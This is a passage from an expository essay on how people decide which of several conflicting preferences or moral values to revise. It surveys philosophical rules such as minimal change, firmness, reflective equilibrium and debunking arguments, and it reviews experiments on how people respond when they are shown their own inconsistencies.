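- She prefers A to B and B to C, so she must prefer A to C.
- She prefers B to C and C to A, so she must prefer B to A.
- She prefers C to A and A to B, so she must prefer C to B.

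If she followed all three instructions at once, she would prefer A to C, C to B and B to A, which is the same cycle in reverse. Narrow scope therefore doesn't help her decide what to change unless something else determines which two preferences she should take as given.

The same people count as fully rational whether the requirements are wide-scope or narrow-scope, a point that Fink, in *The Property of Rationality*, attributes to Broome. Someone who satisfies every wide-scope requirement also satisfies the corresponding narrow-scope ones, and vice versa. Under both versions, the job-seeker's cycle is irrational and a transitive ranking is acceptable. The versions differ in what they require of someone who is not fully rational.

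Critics reply that some ways of resolving an inconsistency are often better than others. The philosopher Mark Schroeder contrasts a person who acts on her conscience with one who stops believing that she ought to do something because she is not going to do it. Both comply with the wide-scope requirement, but the second person is rationalizing.

In *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, Way answers that to be rational, someone must also form and change her attitudes on an appropriate basis, in addition to complying with the requirement. The belief that she won't do something is a bad basis for ceasing to believe that she ought to do it, so rationalization is unreasonable even though it removes the conflict.

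Schroeder warns that adding such principles could bring back narrow scope. If rationality forbade her to change her belief about what she ought to do, she could comply only by forming the intention. But Way's principle forbids her only from dropping the belief for that particular reason, so she may still drop it for a better one, such as new evidence.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that rationality can forbid a combination of two attitudes only if a person who has both can reason from either one to dropping the other. He requires reasoning because a bolt of lightning could make a person consistent by knocking out one of her contradictory beliefs, but this would not be a rational way to change her mind. By the same test, someone who believes that she ought to act but doesn't intend to would have to be able to reason from her lack of an intention to dropping her belief. Kolodny thinks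 this is impossible, because reasoning has to start from an attitude, not from the absence of one. If the test is right, the wide-scope requirement cannot be a requirement of rationality.

Way rejects the test. Suppose a doctor knows that she ought to phone a patient but does not intend to. Her state is irrational, yet she may have no good way to reason herself out of what she knows. Way concludes that a combination of attitudes can be irrational even when only one of them is open to rational revision.

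Kolodny might respond that requirements should specify how people move from one state to another, and that "either form the intention or drop the belief" leaves out the basis for the change. Way thinks the requirement can leave this open, because separate principles about appropriate reasons can rule out bad ways of complying. The doctor may also decide to phone because she wants to reassure the patient, rather than because she believes she ought to. If the requirement included that belief as the basis for her decision, she would be wrongly criticized.

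Way's defence seems successful, but it limits what wide scope shows about particular conflicts. Although the requirement is neutral between the doctor's belief and her lack of an intention, her evidence favours changing one over the other. Sometimes a person has good reason to change one attitude instead of another, and a complete account of rationality should include such reasons.

Kolodny's objection has less force against a cycle, where every element is an attitude rather than the lack of one. The job-seeker can reason from any two of her preferences to dropping the third. Principles about appropriate reasons would rule out some ways of doing this, such as giving up her preference for C over A merely because she has already accepted A and can't be bothered to switch. But they don't favour any of the three repairs, because her three preferences all come from the same rule for comparing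 jobs.

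## Rules for deciding which value to revise

Any of three repairs would make the job-seeker consistent, and the conflict alone gives no reason to prefer one. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing a repair. Each rule relies on further information, such as how often a person made each choice, how firmly she holds each value, or where each value came from.

### Making the smallest change

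One natural rule is to keep as much as possible. Houtman and Maks (1985) proposed a version for choices, which discards the fewest choices needed to make the rest consistent with a single ranking. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, instead look for the ranking closest to the person's choices, measured by welfare loss. For each choice, they count the available options that a ranking places above the one the person chose. They call these swaps, because the chosen option would have to change places with each of them before the ranking could explain the choice. The rule selects the ranking with the fewest swaps in total.

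Suppose a man has chosen lunch at a canteen ten times:

| Dishes on offer | Dish he took | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta, salad, curry | Curry | 2 |
| Pasta, salad | Pasta | 5 |
| Salad, curry | Salad | 2 |
| Pasta, curry | Pasta | 1 |

No single ranking explains all ten choices, because he takes curry when the canteen offers all three dishes but not when it offers curry and one other dish.

Under Houtman and Maks's rule, we discard the two curry lunches, because the other eight choices fit the ranking pasta, salad, curry, and every other ranking conflicts with at least three choices. If we instead pick the ranking that needs the fewest swaps, curry moves from last place to first. The ranking pasta, salad, curry needs four swaps, because it puts two dishes above curry on each of the two curry days. The ranking curry, pasta, salad conflicts with three choices but needs only one swap for each,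 for a total of three.

The two rules differ in whether they count taking your third-best option as a worse mistake than taking your second-best. Apesteguia and Ballester think it is worse, and object that the older rule counts picking the worst of many options the same as picking the second-best. But their rule treats every step down the ranking as equally bad, which is wrong for someone who likes pasta and salad almost equally and can't stand curry. They prove that, apart from the choice of units, theirs is the only measure with seven properties they consider desirable. One of these is neutrality, which means that renaming the options doesn't change the result, so a mistake about a dish that makes the man ill counts no more than a mistake about the salad.

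Apesteguia and Ballester also show that almost every possible set of frequencies has a single closest ranking. The job-seeker is an exception. If we record each of her three preferences once, the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each need one swap. Recording more choices could break the tie. If recruiters had offered her A and C less often than the other two pairs, and she had always chosen the same way, following the rule would mean reversing her preference for C over A. But how often recruiters happened to offer her a pair of jobs seems a poor reason to change her mind about them.

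Frequencies are more informative when a person has an underlying ranking and sometimes makes mistakes. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their rule recovers this ranking if, for any two options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one across all the menus that contain both. Many kinds of random error satisfy this condition, but it can fail for a person who often overlooks good options. Lu and Netzer extend the result to ordinary consumer choice and also find that only some models of imperfect choice meet the condition.

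Preference reversals show why the condition matters. If a person chooses the P-bet over the $-bet eight times but prices the $-bet higher four times, a researcher who uses the rule will conclude that the person's prices were mistaken. Another researcher could reach the opposite conclusion by asking the person for more prices.

Some economists measure inconsistency in money instead. Echenique, Lee and Shum's money pump index adds up the money that someone could extract from a person by exploiting cycles in their preferences. It indicates how serious the inconsistency is, but it doesn't show which ranking the person should adopt.

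### Keeping the firmest values

Another rule is to kethe values a person holds most firmly and give up the weakest one in each conflict. Belief revision theory includes methods for applying a ranking of values by firmness, but someone has to supply the ranking first. If the job-seeker is sure that she prefers A to B and B to C, but only mildly prefers C to A, she should reverse that mild preference.

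A rule that revises the less firmly held value relies on the person's own assessment, which is an advantage. But firmness may reflect habit. Someone who has put pay first for twenty years may feel certain that it matters most, partly because she is used to acting as if it did. Firmness may also depend on how the options are described. Savage preferred Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 until he pictured the gambles as lottery tickets, although the prizes and probabilities had not changed. The rule therefore has to specify when to measure firmness and under which description of the options.

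Economists have similarly proposed treating low confidence in a choice as a sign of error. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea as part of a series of experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. The paper calls a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, fully knew the person's objectives and could calculate perfectly would choose differently.

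They found that people often reported low confidence without necessarily thinking they were making a mistake. Some were unsure whether a gamble would pay off, some thought the options were about equally good, and some didn't know what standard to judge them by. The researchers also warn against relying on high confidence, since people are often confident in their misconceptions.

Confidence in a choice between gambles differs from commitment to a moral principle, so the experiments don't refute the rule in ethics. But a person who says she is "less sure" of a principle might doubt that it is true, find it hard to apply, or care less about it. Only doubt about its truth is a reason to think that the principle is the mistaken one.

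Philosophers who rely on firm convictions usually treat them as a starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls described some beliefs as initial "fixed points" but still allowed a person to revise them.

### Reflective equilibrium

Nelson Goodman first proposed the method of reflective equilibrium to justify rules of inference, and Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics (Beisbart and Brun, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, 2024). A person starts with her judgements about a subject and looks for principles that systematise them. Where the two conflict, she may revise either, and she goes back and forth until they fit together. The judgements can be general as well as about particular cases. Rawls says that people have considered judgements "at all levels of generality" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia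 of Philosophy).

This description leaves open how many judgements a person should sacrifice for a simpler theory. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model that makes the trade-off explicit. It takes in a person's initial commitments, the logical relations between the relevant claims, and a weight for each of three aims:

- Account: the commitments match what the theory implies.
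- Systematicity: the theory uses few principles relative to the number of claims it implies.
- Faithfulness: the person keeps her initial commitments.

A computer program measures each aim on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates their weighted sum. It alternately picks the best theory for the current commitments and the best commitments for the current theory, and stops when neither step changes anything.

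Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, applies the model to four claims from the literature on killing one person to save five:

- Judge: it is wrong for a judge to have an innocent woman convicted and put to death so that rioters will spare five hostages.
- Switch: a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- Bridge: a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
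- Principle: a person must let five people die if saving them requires killing one.

The person starts with the first three claims. The principle implies the verdicts about the judge and the bridge but contradicts the one about the switch. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the program adopts the principle and reverses the verdict about the switch.

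We can use the model's formulas to compare this outcome with keeping all three verdicts as separate principles and rejecting the general one. Both achieve full account. Reversing one initial commitment in a set of four claims reduces faithfulness to 1 − (1/4)², or 0.9375. Using three principles to imply four claims reduces systematicity to 1 − (2/4)², or 0.75.

| Outcome | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Score with weights 0.55, 0.05, 0.40 |
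|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the principle, reverse "Switch" | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.994 | 0.975 |
| Keep all three verdicts | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 | 0.988 |

With the weights in the last column, where faithfulness counts for more than systematicity, the person would do better to keep her verdict about the switch.

The three initial verdicts were consistent, but the program reversed one of them to obtain a simpler theory, so reflective equilibrium requires more than consistency. A value pluralist may see no reason to reverse a verdict for the sake of simplicity, because she doesn't expect a single principle to cover every case.

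Beisbart and colleagues also try a set of four commitments in which two contradict each other. One of the two fits a principle that also covers both of the person's other commitments, while the other fits a principle that covers only one of them. The program drops the commitment that fits the narrower principle. By the model's formulas, the two possible outcomes tie on account and systematicity. The chosen outcome is ahead only because the person loses one of her initial commitments instead of two, so in this case the method relies on the smallest change.

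In another case, two rival principles cover equal shares of the initial commitments. The two resulting outcomes have the same score, and random choices during the process determine which one the program reaches.

Such ties are common. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran four versions of the model with many starting points and weights. Their chapter *General Ensemble Properties* reports that 58% of the set-ups had more than one best outcome, and that the average number was about five. When faithfulness had less weight, the best outcomes were further from the initial commitments and from each other. The results depended so heavily on the set-up that Freivogel and Cacean draw no general conclusion about how well the versions perform.

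Different starting points are a further source of disagreement. Freivogel found that the process tends to bring people's views closer together but doesn't lead everyone to the same outcome, and that even a single starting point can lead to several outcomes. He concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one view without justifying every view. Using a different model, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) found in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* that it is surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. The two results are compatible because people can move closer together and still end up with many different views.

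Beisbart and colleagues consider several ways to set the weights. The method itself might require particular weights, the right weights might depend on the topic, or each person might choose her own. They acknowledge that the last option would make the method's advice unspecific and perhaps arbitrary. Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. In the model, how conservative it is depends on the weight given to faithfulness. But someone who is unsure whether to trust her initial judgements is also unsure how much weight to give faithfulness.

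### Distrusting a value because of its origin

Unlike these rules, debunking arguments are based on where a person's values came from, and they can count against a value no matter how firmly the person holds it. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024), a paper about which values AI systems should serve, illustrates the idea with a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. You no longer have a good reason to hold the belief, even though the discovery doesn't show that it is false.

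An evolutionary debunking argument replaces the pill with natural selection. Its premises are that natural selection shaped some of our values and does not track moral truth, and its conclusion is that those values are unjustified. Dale and Saad distinguish local arguments, which target particular values, from global ones, which target all the values in a domain such as morality. In a local argument, de Lazari-Radek and Singer hold that evolution undercuts egoistic values but not universal benevolence. Jaquet argues similarly against values that come from a tendency to favour our own species.

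Suppose we use this method on the four claims about the drowning child. Natural selection may have favoured people who cared about those around them, since neighbours were often relatives or could return a favour. This would cast doubt on claim d, that a nearby child's need gives a person a stronger reason to help. But it seems to cast as much doubt on claim a, that letting a nearby child drown to save a suit is wrong. Giving up a and d is one of the three minimal repairs, and it would imply that people may let the child drown.

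Few debunkers would accept this result. To avoid it, they need another reason to keep claim a, such as a principle of equal concern for everyone's suffering, and they have to hold that principle fixed while testing the other claims. Someone who doubts the principle could instead use claim d to argue against it.

A global argument, which discredits every value equally, cannot help a person choose between two of them, because it leaves no value to hold fixed while revising the other. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that natural selection greatly influenced our moral values and that we have no reason to think that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors reproduce. If moral truths exist independently of our attitudes, our values would match them only by an unlikely coincidence. Dale and Saad consider the response that we should aim at whatever the true moral theory requires. They point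 out that choosing this aim is itself a normative judgement, so the strongest version of the argument undercuts that choice too. They add that when an argument threatens so many of our beliefs, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument.

Street concludes that moral truths depend on our attitudes. Dale and Saad compare this with how we view etiquette. Nobody thinks the history of table manners shows that they are mistaken, because we accept that different attitudes would have produced different manners. If values are like this, a suspect origin matters only when the person rejects the influence, as when someone decides that the size of the prize led her to set her price too high. Debunking a value then depends on a prior view about which influences should count.

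### Asking which values the person wants to have

A person can also have preferences about her own preferences, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that he didn't want one. If we give the second-order desire priority, he should resist the desire for the cigarette. Similarly, if the job-seeker wishes she cared less about money, she has a reason to reverse her preference for A over B or for C over A, depending on what she would like to care about instead.

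But higher-order preferences can form a cycle too. Suppose the job-seeker asks which of her criteria should decide, and considers what her children need, what is good for her health, and what she would be proud of:

| Consideration | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Pay | Free time | Meaning |
| Health | Free time | Meaning | Pay |
| Pride | Meaning | Pay | Free time |

If she again follows the majority, she wants pay to take priority over free time, free time over meaning, and meaning over pay. She could ask which of the three considerations she wants to follow, but her answer might also be inconsistent.

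Frankfurt thought that the series of higher-order desires can end when a person identifies decisively with one of her desires. This describes how people stop, but it doesn't show that they stopped at the right desire. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are just more desires, so being about other desires gives them no special authority.

Sometimes the first-order desire is the better one. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in, and he blames himself for being too weak to do it. If Huck always favoured what he wished he wanted, he would betray his friend. Someone who follows higher-order preferences selectively needs another way to tell which ones deserve respect.

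### Ranking only where choices agree

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2009) proposed a rule that leaves some conflicts unresolved. As Apesteguia and Ballester describe it, one option ranks above another only if the person never chose the second when the first was available. Green and Hojman independently arrived at the same ranking by treating a person's choices as the result of several selves with conflicting preferences.

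For the man in the canteen, the rule ranks pasta above salad, because he never took salad when pasta was available. It leaves curry unranked against both. His record gives reasons to place curry above or below each of them, and the rule doesn't weigh these reasons.

Which jobs Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves unranked depends on which one the job-seeker chooses when all three are on offer. If she takes A, she has chosen A when C was available and C when A was available, so the rule doesn't rank A against C. It still ranks A above B and B above C. If she takes B instead, the rule doesn't rank A against B. Bernheim and Rangel proved that their ranking contains no cycles if the data include a choice from every possible menu. If she has chosen only between pairs of jobs, the rule reproduces her original cycle. The transitive core, a related proposal by Nishimura, would leave all three jobs unranked.

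The rule is also sensitive to rare choices. Under it, someone who chose tea over coffee a thousand times and coffee over tea once has no ranking of the two. To avoid this, an economist has to exclude the one coffee choice as a mistake or attribute it to a circumstance that affected the choice but not the person's welfare, such as the order of items on a menu. Bernheim and Rangel allow for such circumstances, but someone has to decide which ones qualify.

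Nor is the rule always the cautious option that it seems to be. Apesteguia and Ballester give an example that we can fill in with the following figures:

| Options available | Choice | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | x | 45% |
| y, z | y | 45% |
| x, y, z | y | 5% |
| x, z | z | 5% |

The swaps rule gives the ranking x, y, z, which conflicts with only a tenth of the choices. But the person never chose x when z was available, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks z above x. It uses only the menus that contain both options and leaves out the much larger amount of indirect evidence that x is better than y and y better than z. Whether to count indirect evidence is a further judgement, and doing so is especially questionable when transitivity is in dispute.

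The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise welfare economists who separate true preferences from mistakes for treating each person as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts her choices. They discuss a man who chooses cake if a cafeteria displays it prominently and fruit if it does not. Even with perfect information, memory and reasoning, he might still want cake when he sees it at the front. His desire is not a mistake in reasoning, so correcting his reasoning doesn't reveal which dessert he really prefers.

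Bernheim and Rangel's basic ranking uses only the person's choices, so it does not need an inner agent. The criticism is more serious when economists discard choices. Bernheim and colleagues, for instance, define an improvable choice by the person's "normative objectives", which they represent with a single function. They admit it is unclear what evidence could prove that someone pursued the wrong objective if she understood the options and chose the best one by her own criteria.

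Economists can still discard some choices without assuming an inner agent. Someone who bought the wrong ticket because she misread the date will usually call the purchase a mistake once she notices. To do that, she needs only a view about that ticket, not a complete set of consistent preferences. The job-seeker, however, has not misread anything.

### When several rules agree

None of these rules follows from consistency alone. For the job-seeker, we can prove this by renaming the jobs. If we call job A "B", job B "C" and job C "A", her cycle stays the same, but the ranking A, B, C becomes B, C, A. A rule that used only the pattern of her preferences must therefore treat the three repairs alike. To choose between them, a rule needs other information about her or the jobs, and a reason to think that information is relevant.

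Someone who doesn't want to defend any one rule might apply several and trust a result on which they agree. How much that agreement adds depends on whether the rules' errors are independent. Suppose two values conflict, exactly one is mistaken, and each of three rules has a 70% chance of identifying the mistaken one. If their errors are independent and all three give the same result, the chance that it is right is 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%. If the rules always succeed or fail together, the chance is still 70%.

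Several of the rules rely on much of the same evidence. All three ways of analysing the canteen lunches rank pasta above salad, but they all use the same five choices between those two dishes. Similarly, a lifelong habit can lead a person to choose something often, feel sure about it and list it among her initial commitments. Minimal change, firmness and reflective equilibrium can then all favour keeping that value because of the one habit. Debunking arguments use different evidence, so their agreement with another rule is stronger support, unless the debunker has held the same convictions fixed.

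If whether a value is mistaken always depends on what the person would accept, we can't interpret the 70% as a chance of finding the truth. She could still learn from the rules' agreement that a repair does not depend on which rule she chooses, which she may find reassuring.

Methods based on different evidence may also disagree. Besides measuring confidence, Bernheim and colleagues tested whether people understood the facts of each choice, and whether they showed the same pattern of choices in similar tasks that had no risk and an objectively best answer. They applied all three methods to both people's aversion to small gambles and the common ratio effect. In a typical example of the latter, someone prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because the second pair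 of options is the same as the first with both chances of winning divided by four.

The test of understanding did not indicate that either pattern came from error, but it also missed many objectively bad choices in the riskless tasks. The comparison with riskless tasks implied that people who showed the patterns were making mistakes, while the confidence method implied that people who did not show them were. Among people who understood that the riskless tasks involved no risk, both patterns were much weaker in those tasks but still strong in the risky ones. Much of the apparent evidence against the risky choices had therefore come from confusion about the riskless tasks.

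## What people change when shown that they are inconsistent

A person's values may not determine which of them she should revise, but she can still examine the conflict and choose one to change. Savage did this when he pictured Allais's gambles as lottery tickets and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Since the 1960s, experimenters have pointed out such conflicts to other people and recorded what those people changed.

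### Choosing rules before gambles

People may revise a choice just because an experimenter tells them it breaks a rule. To reduce this risk, Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted to follow. The researchers explained each rule with coloured circles that stood for unspecified gambles. If a subject adopted transitivity and a random draw later selected that task for payment, she would choose between A and B and between B and C, and the rule would determine her choice between A and C. If she declined the rule, she would make that third choice herself.

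The experimenters also offered the opposite of each rule, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. On average, about 85% of subjects adopted each standard rule and about 10% adopted each opposite. For transitivity, the figures were 83% and 11%. This supports premise 2 of the argument from inconsistency, because most subjects accepted transitivity before anyone told them they had violated it.

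Adopting a rule did not help people follow it. When they later chose between gambles, they broke the rules they had adopted 30% of the time and the rules they had declined 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

For each conflict, the subject then saw the rule on a screen next to the choices that broke it. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither, and her decision could affect her pay.

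| Rule | What it requires | Violations | Changed choices | Dropped rule | Left inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Whoever picks an option from three also picks it from any two that include it | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | Whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | Make the same choice when the same pair comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
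| Branch independence | Ignore an outcome that both gambles share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Keep the same preference after mixing both gambles with the same third one | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Take the gamble that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount, and a better chance for some | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All rules | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the few remaining cases, subjects changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices without becoming consistent. When they became consistent by changing only one of the two, they changed their choices 79% of the time. For the opposite rules, they did so only 36% of the time and otherwise dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the standard rules are often mistakes.

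Fatigue may explain why people left some conflicts unchanged. Subjects left 31% of the first conflicts they saw involving a given rule unchanged and 40% of the last, though this difference too could be due to chance. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to choose without a rule, the proportion rose from 33% to 65%, which is hard to attribute to chance. Other subjects may have wanted to keep both the rule and the choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by the economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that a person can follow a rule in some cases and her preference in others without abandoning either in general.

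### Which choice in a cycle gave way

Some rules determine which choice has to change. Someone who has picked a dominated gamble can obey the dominance rule only by picking the other one. Transitivity does not determine which choice to change, so which preference people reversed matters for the job-seeker's problem.

The experiment gives almost no evidence about which choice people change when their choices form a cycle. Only nine of the 41 transitivity violations were cycles among three gambles. Subjects changed their choices in five of these cases, dropped transitivity in two and changed nothing in two. Nielsen and Rehbeck's tables do not show which choices subjects changed, and nine cases would be too few to reveal a pattern anyway.

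The other 32 violations came from a list of choices between one gamble and six sure amounts, from $14 to $16.50. A subject might take $14.50 over the gamble but take the gamble over $15. Since she presumably prefers $15 to $14.50, her preferences form a cycle. She is unlikely to give up her preference for more money, so to become consistent she would probably change one of the two choices involving the gamble. Of the 32 people who had switched back and forth like this, 22 made their choices consistent, and none simply dropped transitivity. Many of them had probably answered carelessly or found the gamble and the money about equally good. The 66% in the table is therefore weak evidence about a cycle like the job-seeker's, in which each preference has a reason.

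In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices between retirement investment plans. Of these students, 237 returned for a second session two to four weeks later. If a student's choices among three or more plans formed a cycle, the experimenters invited the student to rank the plans but let them decline. The returning students ranked the plans in 73% of these cases. By the end of the second session, cycles had fallen from 38% of the possible number to 5%.

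Before the students made any choices, they read about a game-show winner who prefers the first of three piles of prizes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. More than half of the returning students said they could imagine feeling this way. Even so, most people in the experiment were willing to replace their own cyclic preferences with a ranking.

Students who declined to rank the plans rarely defended the cycle. In 46% of these cases they said they did not know which option they preferred, and in 15% they said the options were all equally good. Some of these students may have had incomplete preferences, and their original choices may have been attempts to answer questions they had no settled view on.

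### Repeating the experiment

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data, examining each rule separately and giving each person equal weight. The original analysis had pooled all the violations, so dominance, with four questions, counted for much more than branch independence, with one. People who had violated many rules also counted many times. In the reanalysis, people changed their gambles significantly more often for the standard rule than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

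Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that people do not regard violations of the other four rules as mistakes. The evidence varies by rule. Subjects changed their choices after 79% of violations of consistency, the highest rate for any rule. But they violated the opposite rule only seven times, which leaves little to compare that rate with. The evidence is much stronger for independence, which Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested online with 500 people. Those participants changed their gambles after 31% of violations of independence and after 31% of violations of its deliberately unappealing opposite.

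Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people online. On average, participants who had adopted and broken the rule changed their gambles to fit it in 21% of cases, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The standard rule again had more influence, but both rates were lower than among the original laboratory subjects (71% and 17%). Just over half of the online participants adopted the opposite rule, so many of them may not have been paying close attention.

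The new experiment also removed an ambiguity. In the original, a subject's choice between A and B could conflict with several of her choices from sets of three. She could resolve all the conflicts by changing that one choice, much as one faulty component in Reiter's circuit could explain several wrong outputs, or she could resolve them one at a time by changing the others. Bayle and colleagues varied the gambles so that no choice was part of more than one conflict. Even then, someone who picks A from the pair and B from the set of three can restore consistency by changing either choice.

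### People who keep their violations

Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had adopted a rule and then broken it, so they learned nothing about people who broke a rule they had never accepted. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, let everyone reconsider. They also left out the opposite rules, which might have made the standard ones look better by comparison, and they presented the gambles in a way that could reveal a reason for breaking a rule. Three of their gambles were:

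| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

A single random draw determines the column for all three gambles. Someone who wants to avoid regret may prefer Y to X because X pays €5 in the middle column, where Y pays €14. She may prefer Z to Y because Y pays only €3 in the last column, and X to Z because with Z she would miss the chance of €24 in the first column. These preferences form a cycle, and she can give a reason for each of them.

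Herweg and his co-authors called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it. They called it intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still violating it. Their main analysis covered 237 people and four rules. Among the violations in these two groups, 70% were intentional. For transitivity, the figure was 73%.

These figures depend heavily on whom the researchers count. Among people who had adopted transitivity at the start, the intentional share was only 43%. Declining a rule also doesn't necessarily mean rejecting it. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that a person who expects to follow a rule anyway has little reason to have it determine her choices. People who endorsed a rule to the end but kept breaking it were counted in neither group, although more than a third of the conflicts in the earlier experiment had ended that way. Herweg and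 colleagues' results show that a substantial number of people will keep a violation after seeing the rule beside it, but not how many have considered the rule and found it unconvincing.

### Arguments on both sides

Savage revised his preferences after hearing only one side of the argument, which he supplied himself. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices like the ones Allais had given Savage. People who had violated Savage's principle then read a defence of it, and people who had respected it read a defence of Allais's position. When they chose again, violations were still the most common pattern.

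Experimenters later repeated this test with 147 people who were choosing for real money. At first, 60 people violated the principle and 87 respected it. After reading the argument for Savage's position, 32 of the 60 switched to respecting it. After reading the argument for Allais's position, 33 of the 87 switched to violating it. The number of people who violated the principle therefore rose from 60 to 61.

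The totals don't show that Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers than Allais's did, or that it was especially effective with people whose violations ran in the opposite direction to Savage's own original choices. Among those who had chosen as Savage originally did, 17 kept their choices and 16, like him, switched to respecting the principle. But if we count their revisions as corrections, we need a reason not to count the revisions of people who moved towards Allais's position after reading an argument for it.

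### Trades that cost money

Some economists have traded with people to let them discover what an inconsistency costs. The woman described earlier chooses the P-bet, with its likely small win, over the $-bet, with its unlikely large one, but prices the P-bet at $3 and the $-bet at $5. A trader can sell her the $-bet for $5, let her exchange it for the P-bet, and then buy the P-bet from her for $3. She has then lost $2 and has neither bet. Chu and Chu (1990) traded this way with people who showed preference reversals, and after a few rounds the reversals largely disappeared.

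In *Rationality Spillovers* (2003), Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that people in her position stopped the losses mainly by lowering the price they put on the riskier bet, while still choosing the safer one. They also became more consistent about hypothetical gambles over environmental goods, although nobody was exploiting them there.

People may lower the price of the $-bet because that is the easier way to stop losing money, so the change doesn't show that the high price was the error. Choosing the $-bet would also have stopped the trader. But the woman loses the difference between her two prices, so every dollar she takes off the price of the $-bet saves her a dollar. Changing her choice saves nothing until she switches completely. Her choice may also be more habitual than her price. In the experiment by Loomes and Pogrebna, most people who showed a standard reversal chose the P-bet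 every time.

Trading does not always make people more consistent either. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that market experience could remove some inconsistencies and create others, depending on how the market worked.

### The order of moral cases

Nobody can run a money pump on a moral judgement in quite this way, but researchers have tested whether judging one case changes how people judge the next. In most of these experiments, the researchers don't point out a conflict, so the results show which judgement people adjust on their own.

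The usual cases are the two in Freivogel's example, diverting a trolley and pushing a man in front of it. People who consider the push first tend to condemn it, and are then less willing to approve of diverting the trolley. Considering the diversion first has much less effect on judgements about the push. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer Effects Between Moral Dilemmas*, explain this asymmetry by the causal structure of the cases. On their account, thinking about the push draws attention to how an act leads to a death, which is also true of diverting the trolley. People who think about the diversion first attend instead to how it saves five people. Pushing the man saves them only through his death, so approval of the diversion does not carry over to the push.

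The order of the cases can therefore determine which conflict a person ends up with, even when everyone learns the same facts. Someone who starts with the push may condemn both acts, so their two verdicts don't conflict. Someone who starts with the diversion may approve of it, condemn the push, and then need a principle that distinguishes the two.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which moral cases were presented affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect. In a 2015 follow-up, the effects persisted among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the cases, and encouraging people to reflect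 on different versions of a case did not reduce the effects.

This is awkward for reflective equilibrium. If the order of the cases affects both judgements and principles, two people who start with the same outlook could reach different results because they read the cases in different orders. A person could respond by considering the cases in several orders, but she would still have to decide what to do if her verdicts kept changing.

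A single case can also lead people to weaken their commitment to a principle. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) asked people who strongly endorsed a principle of saving as many lives as possible to consider a dilemma in which almost everyone judges it wrong to act on that principle. Afterwards the participants endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change lasted for several hours. They could instead have kept the principle and decided that their reaction to the dilemma was mistaken, as some utilitarians do, but the principle was easier to change.

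### Correction or new decision

When people revise a choice, they may be correcting an error or making up their minds for the first time. Nielsen and Rehbeck define the mistaken preference as whichever one a person gives up once she fully understands her cycle. If the job-seeker reversed her preference for C over A, that preference would count as her mistake, but so would her preference for A over B if she reversed that one instead. Because the definition uses her revision to determine which preference was mistaken, the revision cannot also be evidence that she found an error that was already there.

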